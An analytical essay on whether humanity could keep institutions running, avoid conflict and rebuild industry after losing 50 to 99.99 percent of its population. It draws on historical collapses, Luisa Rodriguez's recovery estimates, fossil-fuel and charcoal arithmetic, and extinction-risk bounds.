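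Counting survivors alone understates how hard it would be to keep institutions running after a 90 percent loss. Suppose a water company has 20 essential jobs and ten people trained for each. After a 50 percent loss, the chance that at least one trained person is left for every job is (1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup>, or 98 percent. After a 90 percent loss, it is (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 5,000.

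Ten such companies, however, would still have about ten survivors for each job between them. If they pooled their staff, they could almost certainly fill every post at one waterworks, but somebody would have to find out who was alive, move them, and house and feed them. A country that lost 90 percent of its people could therefore keep perhaps one waterworks in ten running if its government still worked, and hardly any if it did not. After a 99 percent loss the pool would have to cover a hundred companies, and after a 99.99 percent loss ten thousand, far more than Britain has.

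Real disasters do not spread deaths evenly. If nine of the ten companies lost everybody and the tenth lost nobody, the tenth would carry on as before. Clustered deaths make it more likely that a rare skill practised at only a few sites is lost, but also that some copies of a common institution survive intact. A 90 percent loss in the United Kingdom could mean that every town lost nine people in ten, or that everyone in England and Wales died while nearly everyone in Scotland and most people in Northern Ireland lived. In the second case, Scotland, which has its own parliament, courts, police and schools, could keep them working.

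The same holds for the world. Roughly a tenth of humanity lives in the Southern Hemisphere, so a 90 percent loss could in principle leave Brazil, Australia and South Africa with working governments. Even a 99.99 percent loss would leave about as many people as live in Solomon Islands. If that country survived intact and everyone else died, the survivors would have a state, and most would already know how to grow their own food. But they would have no factories to supply medicines or fuel.

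The loss of life is unlikely to be either extremely uneven or perfectly even. A nuclear war would probably kill government officials first, while a pandemic might leave half the officials in capital cities alive.

### The Black Death and the Americas

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in 1347–51. By one widely used estimate, England's population fell from 4.8 million to 2.6 million. The plague left land, ploughs, mills and barns untouched, so each survivor had more to work with. By the middle of the fifteenth century an English labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague.

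The English state kept going through the Black Death. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, and royal justices punished thousands of people who asked for more. The king could still tax, and an English army won a major battle in France in 1356. The Church ordained new priests quickly, and in 1350 the Bishop of Norwich founded a Cambridge college, Trinity Hall, partly to replace the clergy who had died.

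Egypt, which lost a similar share of its people, fared worse. Its farms depended on dykes and canals along the Nile that needed large work gangs every year. Landlords tried to extract the old revenue from fewer peasants, many peasants fled, the canals silted up and harvests fell for generations, but Egypt's rulers stayed in power until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517. A modern economy is more like Egypt's than England's in that its farms depend on shared systems that need maintenance.

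The population of the Americas fell much further. Estimates for 1492 vary widely, but a common one is that about 60 million people lived there and that the population fell by about 90 percent by 1600. The decline averaged 2.1 percent a year, although the deaths came in waves. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, during the war with the Spanish, and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac after a reign of about eighty days. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s. Two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession, and Francisco Pizarro arrived as it was ending.

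Disease alone did not destroy these states. The Spanish also killed, enslaved and resettled people, and nobody can say how the Aztec or Inca empires would have coped with smallpox without an invasion. Local institutions often outlasted the empires. Tlaxcala, a city-state allied with the Spanish, kept its own council, which recorded its meetings in Nahuatl a generation after the conquest. So town government can survive very heavy losses, at least when the losses are spread over a century and a foreign empire wants the towns to keep paying tribute.

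The Pacific island of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, came closer to a total loss. According to an essay in Aeon, its people lived sustainably until colonialism and disease devastated them in the nineteenth century, and only 111 were left by 1877. Perhaps 3,000 had lived there in the early 1860s, so slave raids, disease and emigration had removed about 96 percent of the population. The last islanders who could read the local script, rongorongo, were probably among those lost, and nobody can read it now. The language and some customs survived. But missionaries and sheep ranchers were already on the island, so the survivors never had to rebuild a society on their own.

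None of these cases comes near a 99.99 percent loss, which would have left about 8,000 people in all of medieval Europe, or 6,000 in the Americas. Small islands cannot provide an example, because a society with fewer than 10,000 members cannot lose 99.99 percent without losing everyone. If a larger society lost that share of its people, the few who remained probably joined their neighbours and left no record of their own, whereas survivors of a global disaster would have no unharmed neighbours to join.

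### Comparative studies of collapse

Historians have many more examples of states that fell without most of their people dying. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, according to Carrington's interview with him, *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025). Kemp calls states built on domination "Goliaths". He finds that the average state lasted 326 years and the largest ones only 155, according to the review of the book in Kirkus Reviews.

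Kemp thinks collapse was often a relief for ordinary people. According to a review in The Tyee (2025), most subjects of a Goliath were poor and badly fed, and people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. The Aeon essay gives the older example of Egypt after the Old Kingdom broke up. A governor's inscription describes terrible famine, but he had reasons to exaggerate, and the tombs of ordinary people became richer and more numerous.

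Height is a doubtful measure of how well people live. If many die, the survivors each have more land and meat, and their children may grow taller even while trade, housing and safety get worse. The written evidence is also thin, and Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that it omits 99.99 percent of the people who lived in those millennia.

Even if Kemp is right about Rome, most of its subjects were farmers who could feed themselves when the tax collectors stopped coming, which a Londoner today could not do. Kemp makes much the same distinction. According to the summary of his talk *Goliath's Curse* (NDIAS, 2023), past collapses were usually good for most people, but this will change. Past collapses are therefore good evidence that people can live without a large state, but poor evidence that people who have always relied on industry can live without it.

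Haydn Belfield connects this history with the risk of a permanent loss in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*. The volume includes societies that overcame disaster as well as ones that fell, and both are needed to work out what made the difference. Shared decision-making may be one factor. *Democratic Resilience*, a literature review, reports that more participatory societies tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. If participation helped, survivors who already had town meetings and cooperatives would have an advantage. But the causation could be reversed, since people in hard-hit places may have had less chance to keep such habits.

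### Whether a pandemic that killed half of humanity would stop industry

The mildest of Rodriguez's three cases is a pandemic that kills 50 percent of people. Most experts she consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would fail everywhere at once. Some disagree, including Lewis Dartnell and several academics in a Princeton research group on global systemic risk, who think a 50 percent loss or even a smaller one would probably cause collapse. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect the economy to fail once 40 percent of people are dead or not working, though she found no written source for this.

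Two readers of her study argued the point further. The first called worldwide collapse after such a pandemic "nonsensical", because half the people would need half the food and water, and the survivors could abandon the worst farmland, oil wells and power plants and run the best half. Each survivor would have more food, fossil fuel and good land. The reader estimated that farming and energy make up about 15 percent of the world economy, and that much of this goes to luxuries such as meat. Producing the necessities for half the present population might take only 2.5 percent of today's economic effort. People could also work longer hours, and industries could switch to making necessities, as whole industries have switched products in wartime.

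The second reader, apparently David Denkenberger, replied that if workers in critical industries saw a disease on course to kill half of everyone, many would stay at home and industry would stop. He had looked into replacing them with soldiers and concluded that it was not feasible. If large-scale cooperation survived, people could still farm about as well as preindustrial Europeans did, but they would first have to make hand tools, wells and carts very quickly. Without fertilizer and pesticide, modern crop varieties might also yield less than old ones. In the worst case, fear of infection would end cooperation beyond groups of about a hundred, and survivors would have to hunt and gather in countryside that hungry crowds had already stripped.

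Suppose that a share s of people survive and that a share a of the surviving workers turn up. The workforce is then s × a of its former size, and it has to supply s of the former population. The number of workers per person, compared with today, is

**(s × a) ÷ s = a**

The death toll doesn't change the number of workers per survivor. If all the surviving workers went to work, that number would be the same as now, and if only 40 percent did, it would be 40 percent of what it is now. So the first reader is right that half the workforce can support half the people. Denkenberger's objection is about a, the share of surviving workers who go to work, which the halving argument leaves out.

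Population loss reduces both the number of workers and the demand for what they produce, but these effects only roughly cancel out because some systems need a fixed number of workers. A control room for a power grid needs about as many engineers for 30 million customers as for 60 million. Shortages could also be worse while the disease is spreading, because most of those who will die are still alive and eating, and many workers are already staying at home. Cities hold only enough food for days or weeks, so a breakdown in the second month could kill millions of people who would have had plenty to eat by the second year.

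Evidence from the Ebola epidemic in Liberia supports Denkenberger. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026), including Denkenberger himself, note in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that farming shrank by up to a quarter in the worst-hit districts. This was largely because people feared infection, even though far fewer caught Ebola than catch flu. They warn that mass labour shortages in an extreme pandemic could bring down vital sectors, and they study whether countries have enough protective equipment for essential workers to do their jobs safely.

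Liberia's farmers mostly kept farming, however, and the country did not collapse. In the worst districts a quarter were off farm work, far from the near-total stoppage that Denkenberger fears, although Ebola never threatened to kill half the country. Governments could raise attendance with protective equipment, high pay, food for workers' families and housing at the plant. Some countries would probably manage this and others would fail, in which case a pandemic that killed half the population would cause terrible regional collapses without ending industry worldwide.

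If worldwide collapse followed, Rodriguez expects violent competition to cut the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. The first reader strongly disagreed, and the figure looks too low. The world fed about 800 million people in 1750 without industry, and modern survivors would have better crops, large amounts of scrap metal, and about a billion each of cattle and sheep, as well as pigs and goats. The reader estimates that this livestock would provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food. Every 100 billion would feed 4.15 billion people for 24 days.

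### Whether survivors would fight

Sociologists find that people mostly help one another after earthquakes, floods and similar disasters, and that looting is fairly rare, according to a 2003 review by Thomas Drabek and David McEntire that Rodriguez cites. But earthquake victims expect help from outside, and none would come after a worldwide collapse. Rodriguez therefore expects armed groups to seize food and kill their competitors or let them starve.

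Rodriguez thinks this violence would mostly end once there were few enough survivors that everyone expected to be fed, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. If her reasoning is right, fights over food should be worst after the milder disasters. The world's grain stores would last the survivors about 11 months after a 50 percent loss and nearly five years after a 90 percent loss. After a 99.99 percent loss, they would hold more than the survivors could eat, but if an asteroid had burnt most of them, a few thousand people might fight over one surviving warehouse.

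Denkenberger doubts that anyone could defend a large store, because the attackers would also be armed. He adds that if there were too many people and they shared the food roughly equally, everyone would starve. A government that could still ration food and get farms working again might avoid both outcomes, which is another reason a state that survived the first months would be valuable.

Other readers thought Rodriguez had made fighting too rational. One argued that wars are caused more by leaders' desire for power and by revenge than by hunger. In Rodriguez's worst version of the 50 percent case, more than 4 billion people die in the disaster and over 3 billion more die from fighting or hunger, so almost everyone still alive would have someone to avenge. Another commenter said that people would live by scavenging after a collapse, which rewards armed bands that control the leftovers and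 teaches few useful skills. Americans own about 400 million guns. If 99.99 percent of Americans died, the survivors would have nearly 12,000 guns each.

Mutual fear can also start a war that neither side wants, a problem that scholars of conflict call the security dilemma. Imagine two villages that would both prefer peace, where each would lose 100 people in a surprise attack but only 20 if it struck first. The elders of one village would expect to lose fewer people by striking first if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 20 percent. The other village's elders can reason the same way. Because each side knows that the other is afraid, it has grounds to raise its estimate of that chance, and the two may end up fighting even when both have enough food.

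Messengers, marriages between villages, shared markets and a respected judge all lower p. These institutions could be lost at any level of population loss, and losing them would do more to cause this kind of war than losing food. After a 99.99 percent loss, distance would help prevent war, since groups of a thousand would be more than two weeks' walk apart. People with spears and rifles could hardly hunt down every group on every continent, and the reader who stressed revenge agrees that fighting without weapons of mass destruction would probably not cause extinction. The lasting harm would be slower recovery, because villages that fear raids hide their food, keep strangers out and stop trading.

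### Whether a milder collapse could be more dangerous

Rodriguez thinks people who could barely feed themselves would be unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction. The same reader objected that a less extreme collapse might be riskier, because some governments and armies would still work and might regain the ability to launch weapons before anyone restored treaties, clear chains of command or a balance of power. There would be plenty of weapons to use. In his epilogue, parts of which appear in *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025), Kemp says there are around 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads and that the world has come close to nuclear war at least a dozen times.

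The British example makes the objection plausible. After a 50 percent loss, the navy could still crew its missile submarines, each of which carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders in case the government is destroyed. If a 99.99 percent loss fell evenly across the population, the 14 remaining members of the armed forces could not take a submarine to sea. But a submarine on patrol when a pandemic struck might return with its whole crew alive. The danger would also fade with time, because most modern warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years and has to be replaced.

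The nearest historical precedent is fairly reassuring. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads spread over several of its republics. Nobody used one, and by 1996 the weapons were all in Russia. But far less than half the population died in the collapse, the military chain of command stayed intact, and the United States paid for much of the work to secure and dismantle the weapons.

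Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 50 percent loss leads to a large nuclear war 20 percent of the time. Even if every such war ended humanity's prospects, the risk would be 20 percent, well below the 31.6 percent in the invented example for a 99.99 percent loss. Most such wars would leave many survivors. A war would have to kill 99.98 percent of the remaining 4.15 billion people to leave 830,000, the number who would survive a 99.99 percent loss. If one war in twenty ended humanity's prospects, the added risk would be 1 percent.

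A milder collapse is probably more likely to lead to a second war, but less likely to end humanity's future. Milder disasters are also much more common than near-total ones. On these numbers, 50 percent losses would add more to the total danger than 99.99 percent losses if they were more than about 30 times as likely, which is quite possible.

The comparison would change if arsenals grew. The reader who defended the halving argument thinks war threatens extinction mostly in a possible future where one conflict uses millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapons and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. A half-collapsed state that inherited such an arsenal could do far more harm than one with today's weapons.

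## Whether industry could be rebuilt before another disaster

Villages that feed themselves and keep the peace would still have to regain industry before something else killed them. Their chances depend on how long rebuilding would take and how likely people are to die out in any one year until it is done. Luisa Rodriguez estimated both in her draft on recovery, starting from a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants have lost farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering.

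### Farming began several times, industry only once

People domesticated plants independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, all within a few thousand years. Before that, our species had not farmed for some 200,000 years. The leading explanation is that the climate became warm and stable after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez therefore expects farming to return within years wherever the climate allows it.

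Rebuilding industry before another disaster is plausible if somebody has kept seed. The first farmers needed thousands of years to breed good crops from wild plants, and some of those crops now depend on people to replant them. Maize, for example, holds its kernels so tightly on the cob that it cannot sow itself, and it disappears within a few years from a field that nobody replants.

Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez points out that this is weaker evidence than it seems that industry rarely develops, because ships and books carried British methods abroad before any other country had time to invent them separately. Farming began separately in several places only because the first farmers lived too far apart to copy one another.

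Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. Between the first century BCE and the first century CE, Rome had a growing population, wide trade, property rights and rising coal output. Song China had blast furnaces, printing with movable type and water-powered textile machines. Its registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. Growth stopped when the Mongols overthrew the dynasty in the thirteenth century.

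Whether Rome and China came close to industrialising depends on what caused Britain's industrial revolution. Some scholars think a growing population with money to spend is enough, in which case Rome and China were unlucky and survivors would probably industrialise again once there were enough of them. Others think a country also needs abundant natural resources, such as those an empire can take from its colonies. The most demanding theories also require institutions and a culture that reward invention. One such theory holds that the Black Death made labour expensive while coal was cheap, which gave British employers a reason to replace workers with machines. But Gregory Clark found that the wage gains after the plague had vanished within a century. Frey objects that the plague also struck the rest of Europe, and gives more credit to a British government that sided with factory owners against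 workers displaced by machines.

A single case cannot settle this, but it does tell us something. Suppose that industry is equally likely to begin in any year after farming, with an average wait of M years. The chance that it begins close to year t is then proportional to

**(1/M) × e<sup>−t/M</sup>**

Industry arose roughly 10,000 years after farming began, and an average wait of 10,000 years fits that best. An average of 1,000 years would make the wait we observed about 800 times less likely, while an average of 100,000 years would make it only four times less likely. So we can be fairly sure that farming societies do not industrialize easily, but industry may be much rarer than our own history suggests.

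Rodriguez uses the same kind of distribution. Her best guess for the wait is 10,000 years, with a 90 percent interval of 500 to 30,000. For her pessimistic guess, she supposes that only one history in ten would have industrialised as early as ours did, which gives an average wait of 90,000 years and an interval of 4,400 to 280,000.

Survivors might rebuild industry faster than it first developed, because they would know that a steam engine is possible, which the first inventors did not. Japan also had this advantage when it industrialized. It opened its first railway in 1872 and was building its own battleships within forty years. But Japan had about 35 million people, bought machines from abroad and hired foreign engineers. Survivors would have some books and a great deal of wreckage, but no suppliers.

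### Metal, machines and fertiliser

Metal would be the easiest input to find. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel, or 36,000 tonnes for each survivor of a 99.99 percent loss. Even if nine tenths of it rusted away, the rest would equal 1,300 years of British iron production at the 1850 rate of about 2.3 million tonnes a year. Melting scrap also takes far less fuel than smelting ore.

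Some salvaged parts would save generations of work. A lathe needs a long, accurate screw to cut other screws, and engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect the first precise metal ones. Anyone who found a good one in a ruined workshop could use it to make many more.

Engines could still run after petrol ran out. During the world wars, many Europeans ran cars on gas from wood burners mounted on the vehicle, and civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators from car alternators. Rodriguez also mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses slightly less, about 40,000 a year across all forms of energy, so one windmill could supply much of the energy for a village that used far less per person.

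Solar panels would help for a while. Lewis Dartnell, quoted in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, expects them to become useless after a few generations because they lose about 1 percent of their output a year. At that rate a panel would still produce half its original power after 69 years, but cracked seals and corroded wiring would make many fail sooner.

Farmland would be plentiful after a very large loss. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 1,900 hectares for each of 830,000 people, and they could choose the best of it. Keeping it fertile would be harder. Wood ash supplies potassium, and manure or composted human waste supplies nitrogen. Phosphorus is the scarcest of the three main nutrients, because much of what farmers spread washes away. Crushed bones would supply enough for small fields, and treating them with sulphuric acid makes the phosphorus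 easier for plants to absorb. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to make the acid from pyrite, a common mineral, which takes some skill in chemistry.

Rodriguez thinks that with these methods and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people. That would free enough labour for mining, metalwork and teaching. Large-scale farming would eventually need rock phosphate again, and she thinks there is enough of it for several centuries.

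### How much coal and oil is still within reach

Industry needs heat above all. Dartnell notes in Gizmodo's *Could post-apocalyptic humans reboot civilization* that smelting metal and making glass, concrete or artificial fertiliser all take a great deal of heat, most of it from fossil fuels. He worries that the easiest fuel has gone. In the essay's opening, quoted on the blog Afflictor, he says this includes the most easily drained oil and, particularly in Britain, much of the shallowest coal.

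He is right about Britain, but other countries still have a lot of coal near the surface. The United States had 104.6 billion short tons (907 kg each) of recoverable coal within reach of surface mines in January 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024*. Britain dug about 50 million tons in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. At that rate, American surface coal would last about 2,100 years, and the 5.3 billion tons at surface mines already in operation would last 105 years.

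Proved recoverable coal reserves worldwide were about 1,161 billion short tons at the end of 2021, and EIA's *How much coal is left* puts about three quarters of them in the United States, Russia, Australia, China and India. A University of Cambridge climate page estimates that we have burned about a third of the known recoverable fossil fuel.

These figures overstate how much coal survivors could mine, because "recoverable" means recoverable with modern machines. Wyoming's coal often lies under tens of metres of rock and soil, which giant excavators have to remove. People with picks and carts could work only the seams that today's miners leave exposed, until the pits flooded or their walls collapsed. Wyoming and Montana hold nearly half of America's recoverable surface coal, but after an evenly spread 99.99 percent loss they would have only about 170 inhabitants between them.

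Oil would be harder to replace than coal. The first American oil well, in 1859, struck oil at 21 metres, while much of the remaining oil lies under the sea or in rock that has to be fractured. But Britain industrialised for more than a century before it used much oil, so a shortage would matter most to a society that already had steel and railways and wanted cars, aircraft and plastics.

### Charcoal and hydropower as substitutes

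Rodriguez thinks charcoal could make up for missing coal. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, pollutes less and comes from trees that grow back. Manufacturers switched to coal because it was easier to get than timber.

The woodland needed to replace coal depends on the size of the population. A hectare of well-managed woodland grows about 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, which gives as much heat as 3.3 tonnes of coal. In 1850, Great Britain had about 21 million people and mined about 2.4 tonnes of coal per person, so matching that heat with wood would take 0.7 hectares per person. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest.

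| Loss | Survivors | Woodland needed | Share of the world's forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 billion | 59 million km² | 148% |
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 30 million km² | 74% |
| 90% | 830 million | 5.9 million km² | 15% |
| 99% | 83 million | 590,000 km² | 1.5% |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 5,900 km² | 0.015% |

Ironworks need charcoal rather than raw wood, and a simple kiln wastes more than half the wood's heat, so the woodland needed could easily double. Even so, people would have enough after a population loss of 90 percent or more, unless an impact had burnt the forests, in which case they would have to wait decades for new trees. Transport would be the difficulty, because wood is bulky and an ox cart can carry it only so far before the journey costs more than the fuel is worth. Industry would probably return as small ironworks scattered through forests and along rivers, as in Sweden, which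 exported charcoal iron for centuries.

Dartnell's own conclusion is more cautious. In the part of his essay that the blog Subrealism (2016) reposted, he imagines a country with fast streams for electricity and large forests for heat. He thinks industrialising without coal would be very difficult and possibly impossible.

He is cautious partly because coal helped inventors through the years when their machines were inefficient. The first practical steam engines, from 1712, turned less than 1 percent of their fuel's heat into work, so hardly anyone used them outside coal mines, which had fuel to spare. Survivors with a good manual could skip those engines and start with a water turbine or an efficient steam engine. Norway's example is somewhat encouraging because it began making fertiliser with hydroelectric power in 1905. But Norway could buy copper, steel and machinery from countries that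 ran on coal.

The philosopher William MacAskill once proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?* concluded that this would be expensive and often illegal. One commenter on it guessed that a collapsed civilization has a 5 percent chance of never regaining industry, and that doubling the remaining fossil fuel would lower that chance only to 4.75 percent. The guess isn't based on a model, but it is consistent with the arithmetic on coal and wood.

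The date of the disaster matters too, because survivors of one in 2030 would have far more coal than survivors of one in 2200. The world burns nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, which would use up the proved reserves in about 120 years. The same commenter expects only 5 percent of mineable coal to stay in the ground if nothing changes.

### Rodriguez's estimate of the time needed

Rodriguez starts with her estimates of the time between farming and industry, then asks how much faster or slower survivors would industrialize than the first farmers did. She gives a range of multipliers for each factor, where 2 means twice as fast.

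| Influence | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
| Rejection of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

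Most of the speed comes from institutions and values, and she calls her estimate of their effect very speculative. She argues that customs and political ideas often outlast buildings, and that medieval Europe would have advanced much faster if it had understood the scientific method. This seems reasonable for a country that loses half its people, but after a 99.99 percent loss, the survivors might have little more than village councils. Without the influence of institutions and values, her best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years, and her pessimistic guess becomes 10,000 to 165,000 years.

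These ranges also cover only the average wait, and the actual wait would vary by chance. If the average were 3,700 years, one recovery in twenty would take more than 11,000 years.

The last influence in the table is that survivors might blame technology for the disaster and refuse to rebuild it. Rodriguez doubts that this would delay them much. Every group would have to keep refusing for as long as humanity lasted, even though any group that gave in would gain better tools and more food. Enforcing a ban everywhere would take advanced technology.

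By the time she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she thought stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. She did not give a new probability.

The fossil fuels that survivors would need also determine how much warming is possible. The University of Cambridge page estimates that burning all current reserves would warm the world by about 4 °C above pre-industrial levels, or possibly more. *Climate change and longtermism* puts recoverable fossil fuels at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, well below the 5 or 10 trillion tonnes of carbon that some studies assume. Warming of 4 °C would ruin much farmland, but a small population could move to cooler land. The problem would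 be worse for billions of survivors, who would need nearly all the farmland.

### The chance of lasting that long

If the yearly risk of extinction is r, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)<sup>T</sup>, which for small risks is almost exactly

**e<sup>−rT</sup>**

Rodriguez takes 1 in 870,000 as the yearly risk from natural causes and concludes that humanity would have a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovering. But for her longest recovery time, 33,000 years, the formula gives 96 percent. She also tries a much higher risk, 1 in 14,000. At that risk, the formula gives 77 percent for 3,700 years and 9 percent for 33,000 years.

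Her own table has 81 and 32 percent for those two cases. Part of the difference is rounding, since her figures fit a speed-up of 3 rather than 2.7. The rest comes from a different assumption about time. The formula above takes the recovery time as fixed. Her numbers fit a race between two random events, recovery and extinction, where recovery takes T years on average. Recovery then has a yearly chance of 1/T, and the chance that it comes first is

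**(1/T) ÷ (1/T + r) = 1 ÷ (1 + rT)**

The race gives better odds when T is long, because some societies recover early by luck.

| Yearly risk | Recovery time | Chance if the time is fixed | Chance if the time is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 3,700 years | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 33,000 years | 96% | 96% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 3,700 years | 96% | 96% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 33,000 years | 68% | 73% |
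| 1 in 14,000 | 3,700 years | 77% | 79% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 33,000 years | 9% | 30% |

The choice of r, the yearly risk, matters far more than the choice of formula. All three risks come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which estimates how high the natural risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. The lowest figure, 1 in 870,000, is the yearly risk that would give the genus *Homo* a one-in-ten chance of lasting the 2 million years it has existed.

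These figures are upper bounds, so the true risk is probably lower, but the calculation doesn't show by how much. A risk of 1 in 14,000 is the highest that is consistent with our survival so far, and only if we have been extremely lucky, so it should not be taken as a best estimate. The 9 percent chance in the table is a worst case for natural dangers of the kind our ancestors faced. Rodriguez's 1 in 870,000 is also an upper bound, though a less cautious one.

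Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so a long record may reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If that time varies, a species that becomes capable of science despite high risk will usually have done so quickly and will have a short record. Humanity's record is long, which suggests that its risk was not high. In their simplest model, accounting for this survival bias raises the one-in-a-million bound by at most about 20 percent. The bound fails only if species almost never become capable of science early, which the researchers find implausible.

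Extinction rates for other species provide an actual estimate. The highest median mammal rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 vertebrate species per century, or 1 in 500,000 a year. Both are slightly above the bound from the genus *Homo*, which may be too low for a single species because the genus survived while *Homo erectus* and several other species died out. At an annual risk of 1 in 500,000, the chance of lasting 33,000 years is still 94 percent.

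### Why survivors might face a higher risk

The upper bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could ignore modern advantages, such as a large population and a wide geographic range, because these only lower the risk. A disaster that removed those advantages could raise it again.

A small population alone would not make this evidence irrelevant. There were probably fewer than a million people for most of the past 200,000 years, and 830,000 survivors spread over six continents would occupy a wider area than people did for most of that time. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live. Survivors confined to one region would lose the protection of being spread across many environments.

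Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years on average, although an older estimate gives 1.1 million years. If the shorter interval is right, the chance of at least one is 20 percent in 3,700 years and 86 percent in 33,000. Our ancestors lived through the Toba eruption, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. But the most recent eruption of this size, about 25,500 years ago, was in New Zealand, and if the only people left had been living there, they might all have died.

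Survivors would also face dangers that foragers never did. An engineered disease might still be circulating, some groups might recover old weapons, and a village that had forgotten how to forage would have little to fall back on when a harvest failed. Nobody has measured how much these dangers would add to the risk of extinction. If they raised it tenfold, from 1 in 870,000 a year to 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting 3,700 years would be 96 percent, but the chance of lasting 33,000 years would fall to about 70 percent. A slow recovery is much more dangerous for a confined population than for a scattered one.

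In the chain from survival to recovery, h is the chance that a second disaster kills the survivors before they rebuild industry. Rodriguez's calculation leaves out u, the chance that people live on without ever regaining industry, because she assumes that industry returns if they last long enough. If we take the coal commenter's 5 percent as a guess for u, her estimated chance of recovery falls from 97 to 99.99 percent to 92 to 95 percent.

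### Repeated collapse

A recovered society could collapse again. Blanco and colleagues simulated this by running each of ten imagined thousand-year futures 200 times. In their model, a society uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then stays dormant for a set number of years (the recovery delay) and restarts with a set share of the original stock (the recovery fraction).

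In seven of the ten futures, the society collapsed in every run. For these seven, Blanco and colleagues assumed that the society restarts 40 to 100 years after each collapse with 10 to 35 percent of its original resources. In the worst case, the society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units and collapses again after 24 years. This cycle then repeats, and the society is active for 38 percent of the thousand years. Another society, which starts with 800 units, uses 1.3 a year and gets back 35 percent after each collapse, is active for 87 percent of the time.

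The recovery fraction and the rate of resource use made the most difference in six of the seven futures. In the seventh, which had a high risk of random disasters, that risk mattered most. The share of technology that survives a collapse had almost no effect, because the model assumes that better technology does not help a society find resources or restart sooner. The result is therefore not evidence that saving books would be useless.

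The model also assumes that every society restarts on schedule, so it cannot test whether recovery would happen. Its delays are far shorter than most of the recovery times in Rodriguez's range. If the society with 800 units needed 3,700 years to recover instead of 70, it would collapse after 615 years and stay dormant for the rest of the simulation.

A second or third recovery could be harder than the first. Forests and soils can regrow before industry returns, but coal and oil cannot. If we have burned a third of the recoverable fossil fuel, and each later industrial age burned as much before it collapsed, there would be enough for two more, each starting with deeper and poorer deposits than the one before. Rodriguez likewise thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery or a few, but is much less sure about many. Metals are an exception, because they have already been mined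 and refined, and much of the steel in a ruined city would still be there for later generations.

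## Whether the population would grow back, and what that means for the comparison with extinction

A population of 830,000 that grew by 1 percent a year would reach 8.3 billion in about 930 years. At 0.05 percent a year, it would need more than 18,000. If g is the yearly growth rate, the number of years is

**T = ln(8.3 billion ÷ survivors) ÷ ln(1 + g)**

The time needed to grow back depends on the logarithm of the loss, so having a hundred times as many survivors, 83 million instead of 830,000, would only halve it.

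| Yearly growth | After 50% loss | After 90% loss | After 99% loss | After 99.99% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 120 years | 230 years | 470 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 230 years | 460 years | 930 years |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 2,300 years | 4,600 years | 9,200 years |
| 0.05% | 1,400 years | 4,600 years | 9,200 years | 18,400 years |

The world's population grew by about 2 percent a year at its fastest, in the 1960s, and now grows by a little under 1 percent. Between 1000 and 1500 it grew by about 0.1 percent a year. The average from the beginning of farming to the industrial revolution was closer to 0.05 percent.

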